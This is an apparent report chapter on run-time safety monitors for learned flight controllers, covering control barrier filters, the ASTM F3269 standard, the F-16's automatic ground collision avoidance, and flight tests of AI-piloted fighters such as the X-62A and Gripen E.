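The table applies this limit at a distance of 100 metres with k = 0.1 per second, assuming a badly trained controller commands full acceleration towards the target (+0.083 m/s²). For comparison, the last column shows a Simplex switch that looks one second ahead and uses full braking as its backup.

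| Closing speed | Stopping distance | Margin h | Filter sends | Switch sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 24 m | 76 m | +0.083 m/s² (unchanged) | +0.083 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 3 m/s | 54 m | 46 m | +0.044 m/s² | +0.083 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 3.5 m/s | 73.5 m | 26.5 m | −0.020 m/s² | +0.083 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 4 m/s | 96 m | 4 m | −0.075 m/s² | −0.083 m/s² (full braking) |

At 3 m/s, the filter lets the spacecraft accelerate at only about half the rate the controller requests. At 4 m/s, it commands braking of 0.075 m/s², nine-tenths of what the thruster can deliver. The switch does nothing until the last row, where it brakes fully.

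The two designs also differ when the controller proposes something milder, such as coasting at 4 m/s. The filter brakes immediately, but the switch allows the coasting because one second later the spacecraft will have 96 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

At the boundary, where h = 0, the formula gives u ≤ −a, or full braking. The filter therefore never requires more braking than the thruster can supply, provided that the spacecraft starts in the safe set and the model is right. If it required more, the guarantee would fail at the boundary.

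### Four monitors on a simulated docking

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested both designs, the switch and the filter, in three dimensions with orbital motion included. Their simulated spacecraft had a mass of 12 kilograms and a thrust of 1 newton along each axis, and it started almost 10 kilometres from its target. They built one version of each design that used a formula for the safe set and another that simulated a backup manoeuvre over the next five seconds.

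Their main safety rule limited the closing speed to 0.2 m/s plus about 0.004 m/s for every metre of distance. At 100 metres this allows about 0.6 m/s, and the spacecraft could stop from that speed in little more than 2 metres. The stopping-distance rule in the worked example would allow about 4.1 m/s at the same distance, so the researchers' rule leaves much more room for error.

An aggressive controller broke the limits when it flew alone, but each of the four monitors kept it within them. The formula-based filter acted early and never let the spacecraft touch the boundary, while the formula-based switch held it right at the boundary. The switch that simulated its backup alternated rapidly between the controller and the backup. Averaged over 100 simulations, the formula-based filter took 3.25 times as long to compute as the formula-based switch, the simulation-based switch took 11.3 times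 as long, and the simulation-based filter took 13.3 times as long.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend switches for computers with little processing power, and filters for physical tests and operations where the computer can handle them. They also propose a latched backup that takes the spacecraft to an elliptical parking orbit around the target, where it can stay without using fuel, if the monitor is insufficient or a fault undermines it. The last resort is a safe mode that points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

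This study used a conventional controller, chosen because it ignored the safety limits. The results therefore show that the monitors can restrain a controller that ignores those limits, but not what happens when a controller has learned to fly with a monitor already in place.

### Do controllers come to depend on the monitor?

Reinforcement learning involves making mistakes, so a monitor is also useful during training, especially on real hardware. However, the monitor changes what the controller learns. If the monitor always brakes before speeding has consequences, the controller may never learn to slow down.

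Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in simulation for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The researchers varied the task, the learning algorithm, the type of monitor and how they used it during training, and they repeated every combination with ten random starting points. They then tested each finished controller 100 times with its monitor on and 100 times with it off.

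When researchers tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that some had given the safe methods easier starting conditions or more careful tuning. Correcting for this removed almost all the claimed improvement.

The table gives the share of docking attempts that succeeded for controllers trained with one learning algorithm, PPO, and a switch that simulated its backup. In some training runs, the controller received a small penalty each time the monitor intervened.

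| Task | Penalty for interventions? | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Controllers sometimes became dependent on the monitor, and a penalty made this less likely but did not rule it out. In the same comparison, controllers always succeeded at the simpler task of keeping a pendulum upright, with or without the monitor. Chance also mattered, since controllers with identical training but different random starting points did not all become dependent.

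The success rate can hide a controller's dependence on the monitor. With a formula-based switch, controllers trained without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But with the monitor off, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average flight. Controllers trained with the penalty docked 89% of the time with the monitor off and broke a limit only about once per flight.

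The monitor was only one cause of the speeding, since controllers trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke a limit on about half of their steps. This supports one of Hamilton and colleagues' main conclusions, that a good reward function generally matters more in training than a monitor does. The most reliable method across their experiments was to train without a monitor and penalise violations directly. If the training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the controller whenever the monitor intervenes.

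The researchers also tried recording the monitor's corrected command as if the controller had chosen it, instead of penalising the controller, but this worked badly. On the pendulum task, PPO controllers trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the monitor on, but let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 steps with it off.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a case in which the monitor clearly helped. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. On a simulated quadrotor, removing the monitor's override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and tripled one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state. The researchers removed both at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. In a pendulum test with a fixed waiting time, the system was safe,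 but the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the learned controller did little of the controlling.

Dependence on the monitor also undermines the reliability estimate that assumes the monitor must catch only one controller error per 1,000 hours. Controllers trained on the formula-based switch without a penalty triggered 242 interventions in an average docking of 349 steps. A monitor that intervenes this often is the main controller for much of the flight, so a single failure in it would probably have an immediate effect. Testing the controller in simulation with its monitor off is an easy way to detect this dependence before a flight.

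In these experiments, the controllers had complete, noise-free information about the vehicle's state. Hamilton and colleagues left sensor noise and tests on real robots for later work.

### What the ASTM standard requires

Aviation has had a standard for this kind of design since 2017. The current version, F3269-21, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft wrote it mainly for those aircraft, but it may also suit some functions of crewed ones.

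The standard describes an unproven "complex function", such as a neural network, surrounded by four parts that engineers have verified. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch keeps exactly one source in control at a time. A person can act as the complex function or the recovery function.

The four parts must be as trustworthy as the job demands. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those that don't affect safety. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, explain that if the neural network's job would normally call for level A, the parts that guard it must meet level A, but the network need not. This makes the design appealing in practice, because engineers have established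 ways to bring a simple monitor to level A. They can also update the network after certification with less new approval work.

Designers must calculate where the protection works. The standard defines coverage as the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (all conditions covered by monitors) ∩ (all conditions covered by recovery functions)

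Suppose a drone's monitor works from the ground up to 3,000 metres, but its recovery manoeuvre needs at least 150 metres of height. Together they cover only 150 to 3,000 metres. Below that range, the designers must either develop another recovery manoeuvre or forbid the drone to use its learned controller. A ban could exclude take-off and landing, where the controller might be most useful.

They must also measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the docking example, a spacecraft closing at 4 m/s would use up its entire 4-metre margin during a one-second delay. Switching between controllers must not jolt the vehicle, and the system must detect failures of its own parts.

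The ASTM standard recommends but does not require that designers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent chattering and avoid using a monitor to make up for a poorly designed controller. It sets no figure for an acceptable rate. Following the standard therefore produces a sound structure, but how well the monitor protects the aircraft depends on limits that each designer chooses.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe several applications. In one design, a verified recovery function backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. Another design, flown on an experimental aircraft over two decades, relies on a human safety pilot to recover if a controller that includes an adaptive neural network misbehaves. For a cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center, the recovery function ends the flight before the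 drone can cross into a populated area, which may lose the drone but should prevent injuries on the ground.

### Wrong data and wrong models

A monitor's guarantee depends on its model of the vehicle and its sensor readings, both of which can be wrong. In the docking example, suppose the spacecraft is closing at 4 m/s and its range sensor reads 100 metres when the true distance is 90. The monitor calculates a margin of 4 metres, but the true margin is minus 6. Even if the spacecraft brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the target at 1 m/s, five times the docking speed Dunlap and colleagues allowed.

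The standard's input manager would catch an impossible compass reading, such as 400 degrees. It also has to check whether readings agree. For example, if a spacecraft is closing at 4 m/s, its measured distance should fall by 4 metres every second. A constant 10-metre error in the measured distance passes both tests, because each reading is plausible and the distance falls at the right rate. A second range sensor of a different type would probably reveal the error, unless the same conditions distort both sensors' readings.

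An error in the model can do just as much damage. If the thruster has lost a tenth of its force, the spacecraft needs almost 107 metres to stop from 4 m/s and again hits the target at 1 m/s or more.

Designers can allow for errors of a known size. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters whose condition must hold for every disturbance in a stated range. The resulting limits can be only slightly tighter. Assuming 10% less thrust throughout, for example, lowers the highest safe speed at 100 metres by about 5%, from 4.08 to 3.87 m/s. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the stated range, and a thruster that sticks open or ice that changes the shape of a wing may be far outside it.

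### When no command is safe

Every monitor needs somewhere safe to send the vehicle. A drone that can hover can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving and needs room to turn. A spacecraft that has used up its fuel cannot brake, so the monitor must treat remaining fuel as part of the spacecraft's state and intervene while there is still enough to escape. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability for the requirement that any choice made now must leave at least one safe choice later.

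A strong gust or a failed part can also push the vehicle out of the safe set. The filter's optimisation may then have no solution, but the software still has to send a command. Designers need to plan for this case, for example by including a backup that steers the vehicle back towards the safe set. If a collision is unavoidable, the best remaining aim may be to reduce the damage.

Two rules can also conflict even when each would be easy to obey alone. For example, a second spacecraft might be following close behind the first. If one rule requires the first spacecraft to brake at 0.075 m/s² or more to protect the target, and another limits its braking to 0.05 m/s² to protect the follower, no command can obey both.

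Designers can handle conflicts between rules in two main ways. An integrated monitor looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the rules at once. Hobbs and colleagues expect this approach to produce better decisions, but to cost much more and take longer to develop. The alternative is to use separate monitors with an order of priority. An experimental NASA design responds to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so an aircraft might enter a forbidden area while climbing away from a hillside. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the part that chooses between them becomes critical. Nagarajan and colleagues say this choice needs more research.

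### Needless interventions and missing rules

A monitor can also be too cautious. In the docking example, lowering k from 0.1 to 0.05 per second would make the filter brake at 3 m/s, even though the spacecraft would have 46 metres to spare. Raising k to 0.5 would make the filter not override the controller at 3 m/s, but at 4 m/s, with 4 metres to spare, it would brake only half as hard as the thruster allows. Any choice of k involves a trade-off between interfering early and braking late.

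Needless interventions can outnumber necessary ones. If a controller makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, about ten of every eleven interventions will be needless. In an aircraft, false alarms could interrupt the mission or lead the crew to switch the monitor off. Designers can compare monitors by how often they intervene, how much they change the command, how close to the limit the aircraft gets before they act, and how much of the possible flying they still allow.

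An intervention can itself be dangerous. If two spacecraft have already docked, a burst of thrust to avoid a collision could damage both. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend an additional monitor that blocks interventions in such situations, but someone has to identify each situation in advance.

The same is true of the safety rules. The margin in the docking example depends only on distance and closing speed, so it does not stop the spacecraft from spinning, approaching from the wrong side or blowing exhaust over the target's solar panels while braking. A monitor that enforced only a minimum altitude would have allowed the interception drone's hard turn after its target, unless the turn also took the drone below that altitude.

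## What does automatic ground avoidance show about machines taking over from pilots?

Auto GCAS has taken control from F-16 pilots in everyday service since 2014 and is the main operational example of a machine overriding a person in flight. It uses no machine learning, and the human pilot is the unproven controller that it monitors and overrides.

Automatic ground avoidance exists because pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented or distracted, or may have fainted under the acceleration of a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a US defence safety council's study from 2005–06, which found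 that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and pilots turned off systems that warned them too often.

### From terrain map to pull-up

The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter to sense the ground. Engineers added a digital terrain map in the early 1990s. The system now locates the aircraft on this map, projects its path and builds a profile of the ground nearby. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that recovery path is about to touch the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

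The system is designed to wait until a competent pilot would already have acted. To find out when that is, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, but found anything earlier a nuisance.

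Previous designs had used height above the ground as the trigger. A simple calculation shows why time works better. At a constant speed v, an aircraft that pulls n g out of a dive at an angle γ loses this much height before it levels off:

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

The table applies the formula to a fighter flying at 250 metres per second over flat ground. It leaves out the time needed to roll and to build up the pull.

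| Dive angle | Pull | Last height for a recovery | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5 g | 24 m | 89 m |
| 30° | 5 g | 210 m | 397 m |
| 30° | 2 g | 801 m | 988 m |

A trigger set at 400 metres would suit the steep dive but interrupt much ordinary low flying, while one set at 90 metres would be far too late for the dive. The manoeuvre has to be aggressive because, as the last row shows, with a pull of only 2 g the system would have to act almost five seconds sooner, when most fighter pilots would still feel comfortable.

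The 1.5 seconds also has to cover every error in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery. If those errors added up to more than 1.5 seconds, engineers would have to choose between a system that annoys the pilot and one that sometimes lets the aircraft hit the ground.

Pilots keep final authority over the system. They can turn it off, and Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, also mentions an override function. The system starts a recovery without any action from the pilot, so it still protects a pilot who is unconscious.

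### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to a set of open-source versions, gives the clearest explanation of why preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes last. If the system cannot verify the sensor data on the aircraft's attitude, it inhibits itself, because a pull-up based on a false attitude could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

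Avoiding harm has to come first because real emergencies are so rare. By 2016, more than 600 US Air Force F-16s had the system. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, the 12 aircraft that Hobbs and Li count as saved by 2023 would be about one for every 90,000 flight hours. A system that destroyed one healthy aircraft every 90,000 hours would cancel out that benefit, even if it never missed an emergency.

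Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because a pilot who gets needless pull-ups will turn the system off, and it can't prevent a collision when it's off. In an FAA-sponsored study of light aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report that operators often ignore or disable safety systems prone to nuisance warnings. A sudden pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was in no danger.

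Because of this order of priorities, the system does nothing when the data are doubtful or the danger is uncertain, so some aircraft that it might have saved will crash. The designers accepted this because a trained pilot is normally still flying.

### How many aircraft has it saved?

Hobbs and Li give the highest published total, 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. That figure is from 2023, so the number may now be higher. The earlier counts are consistent with it. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air-safety slides cleared for release in 2017, lists four confirmed saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory later reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. An undated page from the laboratory gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

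Each save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and the crash record is a useful check on those judgements. The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 had gone more than eight years without a crash of this type since the system was installed. No comparable group of F-16s flew the same missions without the system, but this kind of crash had been the main cause of death, so its complete absence is hard to attribute to luck.

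The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The figure describes how well the design fits past accidents, not a success rate measured in service.

Air Combat Command reports that before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and recorded no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the 3/T rule used earlier for failure-free hours gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one pull-up in 560 would fail. That limit is far higher than one in a billion, but nearly all of those emergencies would end in a crash without the system, so even a 1% failure rate would be a great improvement. Undetected false activations are the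 more serious risk, and the number of successful pull-ups is little evidence of how often they happen.

### Six design principles

Hobbs and Li draw six principles from Auto GCAS. The system should respond in a way that people understand, give them an appropriate amount of information about what it is doing, cause few nuisance activations, follow ranked requirements, check its own integrity, and allow for different levels of risk.

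A fighter's automatic response is easy to understand because there is only one. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, as its pilots are trained to do, and it can climb steeply enough to escape most terrain. Slower aircraft lack the power to climb that steeply, so the FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three escape manoeuvres, a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. The pilot of a light aircraft may therefore know that the system is about to act without knowing which way it will go.

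To make the system transparent to pilots, the F-16 shows a pair of chevrons on its head-up display, the glass panel that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The chevrons move closer together as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery. Hobbs and Li warn against showing too much or too little, since a display can distract pilots or make them trust the system too much.

Ranking the requirements helps only if pilots and engineers agree on the ranking. A pilot who believes the system is designed to put preventing a crash above everything else will be badly surprised when a doubtful sensor reading stops it from intervening.

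Integrity checks are harder to transfer to learned systems. Most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment and compare their outputs, so that the others can outvote a faulty copy. Hobbs and Li doubt that this is the best remedy for AI, which can fail abruptly and in unfamiliar ways. Three copies of the same network given the same input will all make the same mistake, so voting will not detect it.

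Adjustable risk tolerance lets the system suit different missions. A crew crossing mountains at night might welcome an early recovery that would ruin a low-level attack run. But each setting changes when the system acts, so engineers need evidence for every setting they offer.

These principles come from one successful system, so it is hard to tell which were essential. The case for avoiding nuisance activations is strongest, because pilots turned off the older warning systems that produced them.

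### What pilots made of it

ASASI's slides describe fierce resistance from pilots during development, despite the lives at stake. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that combat systems often had priority over safety systems for funding, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Supporters responded by presenting Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety.

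Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The absence of false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. They also valued its reliability in tests, its warning chevrons and its familiar manoeuvre. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues, who worked on the same research project, that the system did not act sooner than they would have. Some had trusted it more even before flying with it because they thought highly of the engineers.

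In the same project, pilots and engineers chose the most automation they would accept for ground avoidance on a ten-level scale. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the pilots and 80% of the 15 engineers chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job without first giving the person a chance to veto it, and then has to tell the person what it did.

Unlike most operational pilots, the test pilots had watched the system work many times, and some had helped develop it. In a survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% had ever experienced an activation, so most based their opinion of the system on training, reputation and what other pilots told them.

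In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots about the system once it was in service. In the first year of the study, pilots generally received it well and trusted it appropriately. They were sceptical until it proved reliable, and news of saved lives helped persuade them. The researchers were surprised that, according to pilots, activations had not damaged the system's reputation. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected their opinion of the system as a whole.

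These findings suggest that one pilot was too pessimistic in predicting that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, but they do not refute the prediction. An activation is not necessarily a mistake, and nobody in the field study was reacting to a false pull-up that had killed a colleague. Interviews are also better for learning why pilots might turn a system off than for measuring how often they do.

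Pilots could also trust the system too much. The chevrons show how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery, and Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots could use them to fly lower or more aggressively, although the designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Ho and colleagues' interviews suggested that the chevrons might change how pilots fly. If pilots start to fly routinely within the last 1.5 seconds, the system will have to save them more often, and each failure will matter more.

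### If the pilot is a neural network

The monitor's design is the part of automatic ground avoidance that best applies to aircraft flown by machines, because it works the same way whoever or whatever is flying. But adapting it to another type of aircraft takes work. LeClair and colleagues drew on 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, in which a research aircraft used NASA's collision-avoidance software with a commercially available autopilot. The system caused few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. The flights, which had a human pilot aboard and no learned controller, also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

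A network would put very different demands on the monitor. F-16 pilots want to stay alive and nearly always avoid the ground unaided, so the monitor seldom has to save them. A network has only its training to rely on, and in the docking simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, some controllers triggered the monitor on more than half of their steps. The 1.5-second limit would also lose its original justification, which was the comfort of human pilots. Engineers could let the monitor act earlier, although this would reduce performance somewhat. The network would not switch the monitor off in annoyance, but the people who supervise the network might.

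The order of the requirements may also have to change. Auto GCAS leaves a trained human in charge when it inhibits itself because of bad sensor data, but a monitor that did the same for a learned controller would leave an unproven network flying alone, possibly on the same bad data. Doing nothing when in doubt is cautious only if whoever is already flying can be trusted. If there is doubt while a network is flying, the monitor should probably hand control to a verified backup controller or a person who is ready to take over.

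Auto GCAS offers much less support for letting a learned system take control from a pilot. It takes over based on the aircraft's flight path, without assessing the pilot. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) considers systems that would also estimate the pilot's condition. If such a system abruptly took over because it inferred that the pilot was overloaded, it could surprise the pilot, who might then rely on it less. If it took a long time to confirm the pilot's condition, it would be of little use to a pilot who had suddenly lost consciousness. Auto GCAS avoids this dilemma because an aircraft about to hit the ground needs the same manoeuvre whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken.

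The F-16 record also provides no evidence about pilots taking over from machines. The pilot doesn't have to do anything during an automatic pull-up, which lasts only a few seconds. A pilot supervising a learned controller would have to notice its error, work out what was happening and take over in time, perhaps after hours without a problem.

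## What have flight tests of AI pilots shown?

Auto GCAS automatically guards a human pilot. Since December 2022, test teams have also reversed these roles, letting learned controllers fly full-size fighters while pilots aboard guard against the controllers' mistakes. The teams have usually announced what the AI did but seldom published how often it failed or had to be stopped.

### From a simulator to a real F-16

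In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the contest. The program's developer, Heron Systems, had trained it by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated fights.

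The simulation left out much of a real fight. *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the contest, reports that the AI always had perfect information about both aircraft. Both sides routinely broke two training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from nearly head-on. Banger thought years of obeying such rules had made human pilots reluctant to try manoeuvres the AI exploited. In earlier rounds, Heron's programs had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive fights, which in a real aircraft could mean hitting the ground.

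DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) then put learned controllers into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI flights in the first half of December 2022, all against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems, but some differences between the live flights and the simulations.

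Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that by September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, or just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

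Kohler, writing for the Air Force, calls ACE the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as autonomy. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* describes an adaptive neural network that NASA had already flown in 2006–08, but that network helped to carry out a pilot's commands, whereas the ACE controllers chose the manoeuvres.

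Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told reporters that the results of the dogfights were classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. He said the purpose was to show that teams could test such AI safely, as Defense One (2024) reported. The dogfights are therefore much better evidence about the test method than about the AI's skill in combat. The magazine also counts the 21 flights as coming before the dogfights, while Kohler's total appears to include them.

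### What kept the X-62A safe?

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI, and Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The Air Current describes another protection, a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is a Simplex design with a person as the final backup.

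Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, told The Air Current that the AI controllers were "completely unproven". He still rated every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying, because the safety trips protected the aircraft so well.

The unused switch is less informative than it sounds, because a safety trip can stop the AI before any pilot reaches for the switch, and the Air Force's announcement doesn't include the number of trips. Gray called a trip "disconcerting" because for a moment things still look as if they are going wrong. Gray may have been recalling ACE or the many other experiments done with the aircraft.

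Officials also reported that the AI never broke the training rules, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. This is an improvement on AlphaDogfight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a programme update saying that the team developed new ways to train and test the AI for compliance with safety rules because formal verification was not yet available. The early simulations left out the loads that would break the aircraft, so engineers added those limits before the live flights.

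Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the conditions for breaking off a fight: dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. To judge a controller ready to fly, Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, expected it to win more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage. The company does not give the results of the live flights.

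In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A during a mock dogfight (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Task & Purpose reported that the flight lasted an hour, reached 5 g and needed no input from Kendall or the safety pilot. Carrying a senior official suggests that the Air Force had confidence in the AI, but one uneventful flight is weaker evidence that the AI is reliable.

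A less publicised test that September challenged a safeguard more. A filter based on control barrier functions, like the one in the docking example, limited a human pilot's commands in the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success on all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. By the 3/T rule, with test points in place of hours, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in five.

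### Dodging missiles and intercepting a real aircraft

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on HAVE REMY, a project to train AI to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, the company built dozens of controllers and tested them in increasingly realistic simulators. At least five reached the X-62A, which made about six flights that autumn. The crew took off by hand, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The AI flew until it escaped a simulated missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over.

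A Lockheed executive told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a "tactically appropriate way", according to Defense One (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points but does not give the share of missiles evaded. Participants told Aerospace America that some missiles were impossible to evade, and that they mainly wanted to know whether the controllers would fly as they had in simulation. By that measure, even a missile hit counts as a success if the simulator predicted it. The participants agreed that the method had worked, but Lockheed's account gives no figures for how closely flight and simulation matched.

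The AI sometimes flew in ways the crew did not expect. A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling back on the stick. In one test, the AI banked right and pushed instead, which also turns the aircraft left but lifts the crew out of their seats. Such a turn may be a good way to dodge a missile, but a supervising pilot could easily mistake it for a malfunction.

These missiles existed only in software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, pointed out that the X-62A had not yet used real sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights. Live data is harder to work with than simulated data because a real sensor can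 lose its target or measure the target's position inaccurately.

*USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (Ryan, AIN, 2026) quotes a Lockheed executive's claim that AI can perform intercepts "effectively and reliably". The 27 intercepts support "effectively", but judging reliability also requires the number of attempts. Neither Ryan nor the Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), gives that number. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in nine. Kohler also does not say whether the T-38 tried to get away. In a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits, but Kohler gives no results for those tests.

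### AI in ordinary fighters

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the next step was to fly AI in standard fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, controlling a modified F-16 from the operational fleet as part of a programme called VENOM. The conversion kit connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that the modified jets had made their first airworthiness flights only in June.

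DARPA's announcement describes the aircraft but gives almost no information about how well the AI flew. It omits the number of flights, opponents and interventions. It describes the pilot's switch but mentions no equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips. If VENOM lacks them, its pilots have a harder job than Gray did. DARPA will next use the aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which aims to develop AI for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

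A year earlier, in May and June 2025, Sweden had tested AI in a standard fighter. Saab's Gripen E flew over the Baltic under the control of Centaur, an AI that the German company Helsing had trained by reinforcement learning. Helsing (2025) states that Centaur used the aircraft's own sensors and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur manoeuvred for a long-range missile fight and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons.

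TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that on the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from the supporting command system to see whether Centaur could manage without it. They did not announce who won.

The number of real flights is slightly unclear. Saab's press release, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), reports three flights, but Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". Both could be right if the aircraft flew all three times but met only simulated opponents on the first two flights.

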